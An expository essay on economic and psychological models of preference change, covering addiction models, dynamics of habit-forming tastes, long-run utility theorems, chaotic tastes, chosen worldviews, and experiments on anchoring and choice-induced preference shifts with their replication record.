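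Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, uses the third premise to criticise Stigler and Becker's own approach. He argues that the assumptions that keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. For example, Stigler and Becker give no way to measure euphoric capital apart from the behaviour it explains. Jacobs likewise notes that an economist who finds no observable cause for a change in behaviour can still suppose that something unobservable has changed.

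Stigler and Becker's best answer is that their explanations have to work through prices and incomes. Economic theory restricts how people respond to those, for example by requiring that demand curves slope downwards, but it doesn't restrict changes of taste. Even so, this restriction allows opposite predictions about addiction. Their 1977 paper treats insensitivity to price as the mark of a harmful addiction, while in Becker and Murphy's later model, stronger addiction makes long-run demand more sensitive to price. Becker and Murphy cite evidence that even small increases in liquor taxes greatly reduce deaths from cirrhosis. Both models assume fixed tastes, so the opposite predictions must come from their other assumptions. A defender could fairly call this progress, since the later model fits the evidence better, but the success of one such model is weak evidence that tastes are fixed.

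Bradley also sets out three models of how preferences change. In the most restrictive, the traveller choosing between the coast and the mountains changes her preference only when she gets new information, such as a worse forecast. A broader model also lets her prior beliefs change, so she might come to trust forecasts less without learning anything new about the weather. The broadest also lets her fundamental desires change, so she can come to love walking. Fixed tastes are a special case of this last model, so assuming them has to be justified by simplicity rather than generality.

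### What agents would have to know

In the standard picture, an agent's fundamental preferences stay fixed, and new information explains any apparent change. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, call this picture elegant but argue that it misses changes that come from experience rather than information. In their model, each option has many features, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. After a breakdown, for instance, a lawyer may start to care about free time, although she always knew how little of it her job allowed.

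New information alone can't explain some changes of taste. Suppose a man values a promotion due in three years at 10, but is certain that by then, as a father, he will value it at 6. If the drop came only from what he will learn about the promotion, he would already value it at 6 today. A person with fixed tastes who learns rationally can't be sure in advance which way his valuation will move.

For other cases, a defender can divide the options more finely. If a widower no longer enjoys parties, the defender can say that he always preferred parties to quiet evenings while his wife was alive, and quiet evenings to parties after her death, and has only learnt which situation he is in. But many other events could also have changed his tastes. If there are ten such events, each of which might or might not happen, every option splits into 1,024 versions, and he must have had preferences among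 all of them from the start. Dietrich and List object that this keeps the preferences fixed only by making the agent's mind implausibly complicated.

Becker and Murphy can avoid this problem because a stock of past smoking isn't a belief. But their forward-looking addict still has to know, before her first cigarette, how every later level of the stock would affect her. They also allow for people who ignore the future completely and so don't need this knowledge. Those people wouldn't respond to an announced tax before it took effect, though, and the model's most distinctive prediction is that people respond to future prices.

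### Heroin and the brain

Heroin alters the nervous system, so if preferences are mental states realised in the brain, the drug could change them directly, without changing any price or belief. Brain injuries could do the same, and so perhaps could ordinary events such as growing up and pregnancy. It would be surprising if none of these ever changed what a person fundamentally wants.

The best reply is that Becker and Murphy's model already includes the brain. Their stock, S, stands for the physical and mental effects of past consumption, so a change in the user's neurons is a change in S. The function that determines what someone with a given S will want stays fixed. A scientist can reasonably look for such a function, much as a chemist looks for fixed laws that govern changing substances.

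But the 1988 model changes what "fixed tastes" means. In the 1977 account, the user's preference for heroin came from a lasting preference for euphoria and her beliefs about what a dose would do. In the later model, the stock enters her utility directly, and no deeper preference has to stay the same. If a preference is a mental state that ranks one option above another, the twenty-year-old smoker has a preference she didn't have at sixteen. The model has a fixed rule for how her preferences depend on her history, but the preferences themselves can change.

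### Writing the preferences into the world

The same move works for any change of preference. Let s be the state of the world, θ the agent's preference state, and r_θ(s,a) the reward she assigns to action a in state s when her preferences are θ. Now define a larger state that contains both s and θ, and a new reward function

R((s,θ), a) = r_θ(s,a)

R stays fixed even when θ changes. If the transition rule gives the probability of each next pair (s′,θ′), the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so Bellman's equation applies.

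This can improve predictions. A forecast of how Danes would respond to a lower car tax could include the taste for driving that cheaper cars might give them, if someone could estimate how driving affects that taste. The modeller can also assume that people anticipate such changes, as Becker and Murphy do with smokers.

Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, observes that economists need tastes for judging outcomes as well as for predicting choices, and here the device helps much less. Suppose the sixteen-year-old values a year without smoking at 10 and a year with smoking at 4. If she smokes for a year, her preferences change for good, and she then values a year without smoking at 2 and a year with it at 12. Over five years, the totals depend on which preferences do the scoring:

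| Preferences used to score each year | Never smokes | Smokes every year |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has in that year | 50 | 52 |
| Those she has at sixteen | 50 | 20 |
| Those she would have as a smoker | 10 | 60 |

Each row is a fixed function of the larger state, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over another. R as defined above corresponds to the top row, which implies that she should smoke. But that result depends on how the smoker's values are scaled relative to the non-smoker's. Halving the smoker's values to 1 and 6 wouldn't change any choice she makes as a smoker, but it would cut the total for smoking every year from 52 to 28. An economist who wants to predict whether she will start can choose the scale that best fits what other girls do. That would show how much weight sixteen-year-old girls give to their later preferences, but not how much weight a parent or a doctor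 ought to give them.

Now suppose the numbers describe learning the violin. The first year of practice is worth only 4 to her, but afterwards a year with music is worth 12 and a year without it 2. Many people who would keep her away from cigarettes would encourage her to take lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story can reverse people's judgement of which outcome is desirable without changing the formal structure.

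## When a stable process of preference formation yields stable choices

Becker and Murphy's smoker follows one unchanging rule, yet her preferences at twenty differ from those she had at sixteen. Under such a rule, her preferences might eventually settle, or they might keep changing for the rest of her life.

### Process, state and choice

The generating process, the preference state it produces and the person's choices can each be stable without the others being stable. A man may order coffee every morning while his liking for it grows from slight to strong, so his choices stay the same although his preferences change. The traveller who switches to the mountains because of a bad forecast has changed her choice but not her fundamental preferences.

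The process can change too. According to Hayashi (2025), it is widely accepted that preferences form mainly at critical stages of development and change much less in adulthood. A rule that describes how a child's preferences form may therefore not fit the same person at forty. The examples below hold the rule fixed to show what follows from that assumption alone.

Write θ for the preference state and x for the choice. The generating process is then

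next θ = f(θ, x)

If prices and income are constant, the choice depends only on the state, so the next state depends only on the present one:

next θ = F(θ)

A fixed point is a state θ* with F(θ*) = θ*. Someone who reaches it keeps the same preferences and goes on making the same choices. People who start nearby converge to θ* if the slope of F at θ* is between −1 and 1. With a slope of 0.5, the gap between a person's state and θ* halves each round. With a slope of −0.5, the gap also halves but changes sign, so the person overshoots θ* by less each time. With a slope of 1.2, the gap grows by 20 percent each round.

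This kind of overshooting can happen across generations. *Optimal growth when tastes are inherited* (de la Croix and Michel, 1999) studies an economy in which children inherit their parents' aspirations for a standard of living, and finds that even the best possible growth path may swing back and forth before it settles.

### Three coffee drinkers

Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how used a person is to coffee as opposed to tea, and call it her taste. Let x be the share of coffee in what she drinks this month. Her taste moves towards what she drinks:

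next s = s + k(x − s)

The number k is the speed of adjustment. With k = 0.2, her taste moves a fifth of the way each month.

A moderate drinker has k = 0.2 and chooses x = 0.3 + 0.4s. Some of her coffee is what the office serves, and her taste affects the rest. Substituting her choice into the update gives next s = 0.88s + 0.06, which has one fixed point, at 0.5. Because the slope is 0.88, the gap between s and 0.5 shrinks by 12 percent each month, and she ends up at 0.5 wherever she began.

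An enthusiast also has k = 0.2 but exaggerates her leanings, with x = s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). At a taste of 0.6, she drinks 69 percent coffee. Her rule has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope is 0.8 at 0 and 1, so nearby tastes converge to those points, but it is 1.2 at 0.5, so nearby tastes move away. An enthusiast who starts above 0.5 ends up drinking only coffee, and one who starts below it, only tea.

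A variety-seeker has k = 0.6 and wants whichever drink she is less used to. She drinks only coffee if s is below 0.5 and only tea otherwise. Her next taste is 0.4s + 0.6 after a month of coffee and 0.4s after a month of tea. No value of s stays the same from one month to the next, and her taste ends up alternating between 2/7 and 5/7, or about 0.29 and 0.71.

| Taste of the | Start | 1 month | 5 months | 20 months | 21 months |
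|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate drinker | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| moderate drinker | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| enthusiast | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| enthusiast | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| variety-seeker | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| variety-seeker | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Even when the rule that forms a person's preferences never changes, their choices can settle, depend on where the person started, or never stop changing.

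The essay *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* uses dependence on the starting point to explain why some people become fans of an art form while others stay indifferent, and why some nations drink coffee and others tea. On this account, two nations could form their preferences by the same rule and differ only because of an early accident.

People whose tastes form quickly can also be less stable for that reason alone. If the variety-seeker's speed of adjustment, k, were 0.2, s would still alternate, but only between about 0.44 and 0.56. Under a gentler rule, x = 2.5 − 4s, cut off at 0 and 1, the slope at 0.5 is 1 − 5k. With k = 0.2 the slope is 0 and s soon settles at 0.5, whereas with k = 0.6 the slope is −2 and s again swings between 0.29 and 0.71.

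### Adding random shocks

Real tastes also get knocked about by holidays, illnesses and new flatmates. Suppose a random shock of typical size 0.02 hits s every month.

Any shock to the moderate drinker loses half its effect within six months. Her taste keeps changing, but it typically stays within about 0.04 of 0.5. A forecast of her drinking in ten years is about as good as one for next year.

For the enthusiast, a small shock can have a lasting effect. If she is at 0.51 and a bad cup of coffee takes her to 0.49, she will drift toward drinking only tea. Near 1 she is much less likely to switch, because shocks there fade by a fifth each month, and only a very large one or a long unlucky run could take her below 0.5. If such shocks are possible, though, she will eventually switch, and later switch back. Her diary would show years of stable taste interrupted by sudden changes. Over a long enough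 period, her starting point would stop mattering.

Shocks mostly affect when the variety-seeker switches drinks. If she is at 0.29 after a month of tea and a shock raises her to 0.54, she drinks tea for a second month and then resumes alternating.

### Short-run and long-run demand

Economists came to these questions by studying consumers' habits. A consumer's short-run demand is what she buys at given prices with her present tastes. Her long-run demand is what she buys once her tastes have adjusted to her own purchases, so it is a fixed point. In *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, Pollak (1970) studied the conditions under which purchases converge to such a point when demand is linear.

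Suppose a woman has £90 a week to spend, and each week half as many coffees as she bought the week before feel like necessities. She pays for those first, then spends a fifth of what is left on more coffee. At £3 a cup she buys ten a week. Five are necessities, which cost £15, and she buys five more with a fifth of the remaining £75. If the price falls to £2, the five necessities cost £10, and a fifth of the remaining £80 buys eight more, so she buys 13. The next week she has more necessities and buys 14.2, and her purchases continue to rise towards 15. At the same £2 price, someone with the same budget who had never drunk coffee would start at nine cups a week and also approach 15.

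In the long run this woman spends exactly a third of her income on coffee, whatever the price. Someone with no habits and the fixed utility function ⅓ ln(coffee) + ⅔ ln(everything else) would do the same. An economist who saw only her long-run purchases could treat her as having fixed tastes.

Von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, proved that in a world with two goods, under certain conditions, there is a fixed utility function behind long-run demand, and conjectured that the result extended further. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, found a counterexample. He showed that when habits are linear and demand is linear in income, a long-run utility function exists only if short-run demand comes from an additive utility function, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each good.

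The coffee drinker's case works out neatly because her utility is additive, meaning that the benefit of one good doesn't depend on how much of another she has. Additivity is a poor approximation for coffee and milk, though it may be tolerable for broad categories such as food and housing.

### What a long-run preference requires

Three decades later, von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, returned to the problem with any number of goods. In his model a list of numbers, q, records the influence of past consumption, and it changes at the rate

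dq/dt = Qx − αq

This is the coffee drinkers' rule in continuous time. Q maps each good to its effect on tastes, and α sets how fast old influences fade. At every moment, the consumer picks the best affordable bundle according to her current q.

The theorem depends on the idea of an improving path. This is a sequence of changes in consumption in which the consumer, judging by her tastes at each moment, never finds her present bundle worse than the one she has just left, and at the end finds it strictly better. Besides technical conditions, such as continuity and a desire for more of everything, von Weizsäcker makes two main assumptions:

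- At given prices, a consumer ends up with the same long-run demand whatever tastes she started with.
- No improving path leads back to the bundle where it began, if the consumer was used to that bundle at the start.

A fixed function V therefore generates her long-run demand. V ranks bundle x above bundle y exactly when an improving path leads from y to x.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose long-run choices were inconsistent, so that a woman settles on A when she could afford B, on B when she could afford C, and on C when she could afford A. Start her at B, with tastes adapted to it, and give her slightly less than the budget at which she settles on A. If the shortfall is small enough, she can still afford something she prefers to B. Each adjustment is an improvement by her tastes at the time, and she settles close to A. Then let her move to A, which she strictly prefers by her tastes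 at that point. The same method takes her from A to C, and then back to B through improvements alone, which the second assumption rules out.

The enthusiast violates the assumption that the starting point doesn't matter, since at the same prices she ends up drinking only coffee or only tea depending on where she began. Von Weizsäcker concedes that this assumption probably fails for people who, like her, prefer extremes to mixtures. The variety-seeker violates the assumption that a series of improvements never leads back to its starting point. Each switch of drink is an improvement by her tastes at the time, but after two switches she is back where she started.

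Von Weizsäcker defends the condition that improvements never circle by arguing that preferences are adaptive. People value what they have more highly once they are used to it, so each step away from a bundle makes returning to it less attractive. He showed in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) that improvements never circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for familiar food, and notes that experiments on status quo bias suggest the same. He is less persuaded by von Weizsäcker's argument that preferences must be adaptive because human conduct is predictable and institutions are stable. Much conduct is unpredictable, institutions change all the time, and theories without adaptive preferences could also explain a fair amount of order. Vanberg points out that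 alcohol and tobacco fit the adaptive pattern well, although few people would want to start on that path of "improvements". V therefore describes what a consumer's tastes can lead her to choose, but not whether she is better off as a result.

Adaptive preferences also imply that, after allowing for changes in real income, people respond more strongly to prices in the long run than in the short run. The coffee drinker fits this pattern, drinking 13 cups at first and 15 later. But *Price Effects in the Short and in the Long Run* (Dragone and Vanin, 2015) shows that in a broad class of models, including some with habits, a lasting price rise can move demand one way in the short run and the opposite way in the long run.

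A person's plans may also fail to reveal that her tastes change. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei give conditions under which someone whose tastes will change makes a plan that she never revises and that a person with fixed tastes could also have made.

### Variety, cycles and chaos

People plainly do seek variety, and Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, thought this was reason enough to reject long-run utility functions as a general account of consumers. In his model, consuming a good strengthens the preference for it until it takes up half of income, and beyond that point weakens it. If z is the share of income spent on the good, its price is 1 and m is income, then

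next z = αm²z(1 − z)

where α measures how strongly experience affects taste. Everything depends on αm². Take α = 1/10,000. With an income of 130, αm² is 1.69 and the consumer settles at spending about 41 percent of her income on the good. With an income of 180, it is 3.24 and she alternates between about 50 and 81 percent. With an income of 195, it is 3.80 and her spending never settles or repeats.

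At that income, tiny differences in past spending lead to large differences later. If one consumer starts by spending 30 percent of her income on the good and another starts at 31 percent, eight periods later the first spends 18 percent and the second 82 percent, though both follow the same rule and neither has had a random shock. Day suggests that a similar rule could explain alcoholism, with long spells of near-sobriety broken by binges at irregular intervals. He offers no data to test this. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics entry on chaos reports no definitive evidence of chaos in economics, despite attempts to distinguish it from random fluctuation. Ordinary cycles of taste require much weaker assumptions than chaos does.

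Cycling need not be irrational either. Day imagines someone who can afford either a skiing trip or a beach holiday each year. Suppose the one she didn't have last year is worth 10 to her, and a repeat is worth 6. She alternates, and if she foresees her own tastes perfectly she will also plan to alternate, because every repeat is worth 4 less to her. Her preference between skiing and the beach reverses every year, yet she never regrets or revises her plan. In the chaotic version, though, this kind of planning soon becomes impossible, because any small error about her present state would ruin her forecast of what she will want a few periods later.

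The results so far hold prices constant. Day also shows that two processes can each be stable alone but unstable together. He models two groups of traders, each owning a different good, and a dealer who raises the price of one good when demand for it exceeds supply. With fixed tastes and suitable numbers, an adjustment halves the error in a price that is slightly too high. In the version with adaptive tastes, each group gradually loses interest in its own good and comes to want only the other group's. Those tastes would settle if prices were constant. But the dealer is now adjusting the price to demand from traders whose tastes have changed, and with the same numbers each adjustment roughly doubles a small error.

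Preferences and surroundings can also stabilize together. Bowles (2011), in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, models a society in which markets weaken civic values, such as honesty towards strangers, and people rely more on markets where those values are weak. In equilibrium, neither the level of civic values nor the extent of the market changes. Bowles mentions a related model with more than one stable equilibrium, so two societies with the same underlying rules could end up with different values and institutions. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (2002) describes a similar loop for attitudes to risk, which depend on the market risks people face.

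### Choosing a worldview

In all these models, tastes change as a by-product of what people do. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) instead lets people choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. Today a person picks the worldview she will act on tomorrow. She judges the result partly by that worldview and partly by the one she holds today, which gets weight λ. A low λ means she has a flexible mindset.

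Take the lawyer again, and suppose she can value her life either by her career or by her free time:

| | Long hours | Short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Career worldview | 10 | 4 |
| Free-time worldview | 3 | 12 |

The lawyer now holds the career worldview and works long hours, which she scores at 10. If λ = 0.5, she scores a move to the free-time worldview, with short hours, at 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, so she stays. A colleague who already holds the free-time worldview scores her own life at 12 and a move to the career worldview at 6.5, so she stays too. Someone torn between the two adopts the career worldview completely if she starts with more than about 73 percent of her weight on it, and the free-time worldview completely if not. This repeats the enthusiast's pattern, but in one step. If λ were 0.1, the lawyer would score the move at 11.2 and make it.

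Bernheim and colleagues prove that a temporary restriction can have permanent effects in such cases. Suppose a law bans long hours for some years. If the lawyer keeps her career worldview, she spends those years living a life she scores at 4. If the ban is long enough, she changes her worldview when it begins, and she no longer wants long hours when it ends.

Sometimes one worldview makes a person happier whatever she does, as forgiveness might compared with resentment. She then ends up with that worldview wherever she starts, but she may get there in steps. A resentful woman may like the idea of feeling better but dislike what a forgiving person would do, such as inviting her brother to dinner. She softens only a little at first, because she knows that if she softened more she would also go further in how she acts. She still refuses to invite him at that stage, but she eventually does.

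People cannot cycle between worldviews, even if they naively expect each new one to last forever. A person switches only if she will rate her life more highly under the new worldview than she does now under the old one. The lawyer can move from a rating of 10 to a rating of 12, but not back. These ratings play the same role as V in von Weizsäcker's theory, since both give a fixed ranking that a person can only move up.

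The theory requires that people can choose their worldview, whereas Bowles thinks people acquire most of their preferences without choosing them. It also requires scores that are comparable across worldviews, because their scale affects the choice, as it did with the smoker's values. If the free-time scores were half as large, the lawyer with λ = 0.1 would stay where she is. Finally, the theory assumes that the scores in the table never change, however long someone has held a worldview. If ambition and leisure both grew stale with time, the lawyer could spend her life moving between them, as Day's holidaymaker moves between the mountains and the sea.

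## Orderly choices without settled preferences

At a fixed point of preference formation, a person's choices are stable because her preferences have settled. But her choices can also look stable and orderly when she had no settled view of the options before someone asked her. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering, instead of reporting one she already had.

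Economists often infer settled preferences from orderly demand, such as people buying less of a good as its price rises. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that this inference is weak, because even people who choose at random from what they can afford will, on average, buy less of a good when it costs more. Suppose each of a thousand shoppers has £60 and spends a random share of it on coffee, with every share equally likely. They spend about £30 each on average, enough for 15 cups at £2 or 10 at £3, so demand falls as the price rises even though their choices don't reflect any preference.

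Becker's point concerns averages over many shoppers, but a single shopper choosing at random would look erratic. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) looked for individuals whose choices fit together sensibly but rest on an arbitrary starting point, a pattern that is harder to detect.

### Pricing a keyboard and a noise

In their first experiment, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay for each one. A few answers led to real purchases, under rules that gave students no reason to misstate their values.

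Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Their rankings within each kind of product were orderly even though the amounts they offered depended heavily on an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor.

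The students may have been unsure how good the products were. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues removed that uncertainty by having 132 people price an unpleasant noise after hearing 30 seconds of it. One group first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another whether they would do so for 50 cents, and a third got no such question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, and repeated this until they had priced each length three times.

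People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those with no anchor. All three groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and raised their prices by similar proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, even though many people had heard the noise several more times by then.

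### The first answer as a precedent

Ariely and colleagues propose that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that a first choice within the range becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose a woman would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. The last two digits of her Social Security number are 25, so she is asked whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25. Her range doesn't settle the question, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. To be consistent, she must from then on value the ordinary wine at $25 or more, and the rare one at more than that. Someone who later saw only her prices would find them consistent.

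A third experiment shows how much can depend on the first price. Ninety students priced longer stretches of the same noise, half of them starting with the shortest and half with the longest:

| Average price asked | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Each row is what you would expect from people who know how much they dislike the noise. But the two groups started with fairly similar prices for very different durations, then adjusted them in opposite directions. As a result, the students who began with the shortest noise asked for about 50 percent more than the other group for the same 300 seconds.

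If people took anchors as information, the order in which they saw them should not matter. Another experiment tested this with three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. By the third sound, both groups had seen all three numbers, yet the group that began with 90 cents asked for 63 cents and the group that began with 10 cents asked for 45. The first anchor had more influence than the latest one, even though it had come with a different sound.

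Trading did not remove the anchor's effect either. When groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to be paid for listening, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups with a high anchor stayed well above groups with a low one. People in a market can therefore come to agree on a price that depends on an arbitrary starting number.

The anchors changed the sums people named, but it is less clear that they changed anyone's preferences. After the third experiment, students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. It also had no detectable effect on whether people would rather hear a sound or have a finger squeezed in a vice. A final experiment did find an effect without money. People first answered a question that mentioned either one or three minutes of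 noise, then chose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. To avoid the drink, the one-minute group would put up with 82 seconds of noise on average, and the three-minute group 162 seconds. The anchor therefore seems to affect how people trade off the particular things it connects, but not how they compare other things.

On this account, people respond sensibly to a change they notice but have little idea whether the original level was right. Ariely and colleagues quote the economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that a sudden duty on a wine might stop people drinking it, while a duty that started small and rose slowly might not. An economist studying the sudden duty would find a strong response to price, but would be wrong to conclude that people had carefully weighed the wine against its cost when deciding how much to drink before the duty.

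Such people could also pass formal tests of consistent choice. A woman who remembers all her past choices and refuses to contradict them will have transitive preferences, whatever led to her first choice.

### The replication record

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects than the very large ones in the original experiments. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), ran four experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits. (WTP, willingness to pay, is the most a buyer would give, and WTA, willingness to accept, is the least a seller would take.) When 79 students set selling prices for six goods, the correlation between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original classroom experiment. For five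 of the goods, students with anchors in the top fifth set prices only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high as those with anchors in the bottom fifth. Anchors had no significant effect on the selling prices that 108 other students set for simple lottery tickets. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small.

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students given the higher anchor asked for 29 percent more than those given the lower one. This was about half the original difference and was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). The gap appeared only when every price above 100 cents was counted as 101, as in the original study.

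Maniadis and colleagues also explain why a striking first result deserves caution even if the researchers did nothing wrong. In their example, one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and ten teams test each one. Each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The first significant result then has only a 22 percent probability of reflecting a real effect, because ten teams had ten chances to produce a false alarm. One successful replication raises that probability to 56 percent, and two raise it to 91 percent.

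Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), three psychologists who write the blog Data Colada, replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the Bologna result fits the original. They pointed out that the new estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with no effect and also with one larger than the original. Nearly half the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not reduce them much. People also round small sums, so an anchor that doubled someone's price from 3 cents to 6 might go undetected if she wrote 5 either way.

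They sensibly suggested getting round the problem by comparing the effect of the anchor with the effect of duration. In the original, going from 10 to 60 seconds raised prices by 134 percent and the higher anchor raised them by 50 percent. In Bologna the figures were 84 and 29 percent. In both cases the anchor's effect was a little over a third of the effect of duration. The reply is a convincing defence against the charge of a failed replication, but an experiment this imprecise can't confirm the original either. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing conclusions from one small study, and noted that the original data from the noise experiment are lost.

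Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three new experiments with American students and found that raising the anchor number by one dollar raised the price people would pay by 19 to 26 cents. They varied the features that might explain why earlier teams had disagreed, including where the number came from, whether the study took place in a class or a laboratory, and what students thought the study was for. None of these made a detectable difference. The effect did depend on whether the anchors fell among prices people might plausibly pay. Hardly anyone would pay even $25 for the box of chocolates, so an anchor of $75 had no more effect than one of $25.

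*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, is the broadest summary, a meta-analysis of 53 studies from 24 articles. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.286 if one assumes that the true effect is the same in every study, and 0.267 (95 percent confidence interval 0.194 to 0.338) if one lets it vary. The second figure means that the anchor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in prices, compared with 10 to 27 percent, depending on the good, in the original classroom experiment. Whether real money was at stake made no discernible difference. However, results varied a lot between studies, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the average may be too high if small studies with weak results went unpublished.

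Anchors that had some apparent relevance to the product had about twice the effect of explicitly random ones, with correlations of 0.415 and 0.205. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, think this difference is the main reason for the disagreement. They had 316 people in Amsterdam price a bottle of wine after rolling a die to produce their own anchor, so that nobody could mistake the number for a clue to the wine's value. People with high anchors asked for €6.07 on average and people with low ones €5.79, a difference that was not significant in a study large enough to detect a moderate effect. When they pooled earlier experiments with real payments, they found no effect where the number was plainly meaningless and a sizeable one where people might have thought it informative. Social security digits fall in the second group, because about a third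 of the participants in one older experiment said they had found them informative.

If that is right, much of the effect comes from mistaken beliefs. Someone who takes $70 as a hint about the shop price has reason to offer more, and her preference for the product over the money follows from a false belief. This explanation works less well for a noise that people have just heard and no shop sells. It also rests on few studies, since every experiment in the "plainly meaningless" group came from the Amsterdam team or Fudenberg's. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, numbers that students drew from a shuffled deck worked as well as social security digits, although Ioannidis and colleagues object that the instructions never ruled out a link between the cards and the true price.

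Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of the original claim. Irrelevant numbers influence what people say they will pay, at least when the numbers could seem relevant, but most of the variation in prices has other causes. People seem to have a rough idea of what a keyboard is worth to them and to make up some of the precision in their answers on the spot.

### How long an arbitrary price lasts

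A valuation that someone made up on the spot could still become a lasting preference. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, gave students a random price and then asked for their valuations of the same goods weeks later. Right after students saw the random price, each extra dollar in it raised their valuations by about 24 cents. The effect fell sharply in the first week, then levelled off, and was about 14 cents after eight weeks.

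These results also cast doubt on the idea that people deliberately stay consistent with a precedent. Only 41 of the 146 students who guessed their random number at the end got it right, and the anchoring effect was no stronger among them. In a second study, with 628 people online, half said only whether they would buy at the random price in the first session, without stating a valuation. A week later, the anchor affected their valuations as much as it affected those of people who had stated one at the start. People whose valuations contradicted their first yes-or-no answer were, if anything, more strongly anchored than the rest. Yoon and Fong suggest instead that considering a price leads people to think of reasons why the item might be worth that much, and that some of those reasons persist.

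Bowles's standard requires a preference to persist and to carry over to new situations. An anchored valuation meets the first condition, since it lasts for weeks, but the experiments with annoyances and the vice found no sign that it carries over to other comparisons.

### Does choosing change what people like?

In the anchoring experiments, an outside number influences the first choice. Other researchers have asked whether choosing itself changes preferences. In the classic experiment, reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had women rate household products such as a toaster and a radio. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep and rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had similar ratings at first.

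Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives, and for half a century they took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people relieve by deciding that it wasn't so attractive. Another possibility is that people infer what they like from what they have chosen, much as Ariely's team suggests they do with prices.

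Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. They assume only that ratings measure people's preferences imperfectly and that choices depend at least partly on those preferences.

Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a seascape poster and 4 for a portrait, and neither ever changes. Her ratings are noisy, so any of them may be a point too high or too low. In the first round she gives both posters a 5. The experimenter wants a difficult choice, so he offers her these two, and she takes the seascape because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her errors are independent of the first ones, so on average the seascape gets 6 and the portrait 4. The chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, as dissonance theory predicts, but only because the first ratings were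 wrong. Another woman who gave both a 5 may truly prefer the portrait, but then she will choose the portrait. The errors therefore don't cancel out across people, because the chosen poster is again the one that was first rated too low.

Chen and Risen tested this by changing the order of events. In their control condition, people rated the items twice and chose only afterwards. A choice can't affect a rating that came before it, yet the spread still appeared. The effect of choosing is therefore the spread in the usual order minus the spread in the control. If the usual order gives a spread of 2.5 and the control gives 2, choosing accounts for 0.5. The control may be too strict, since someone who has just rated the seascape higher may choose it for that reason.

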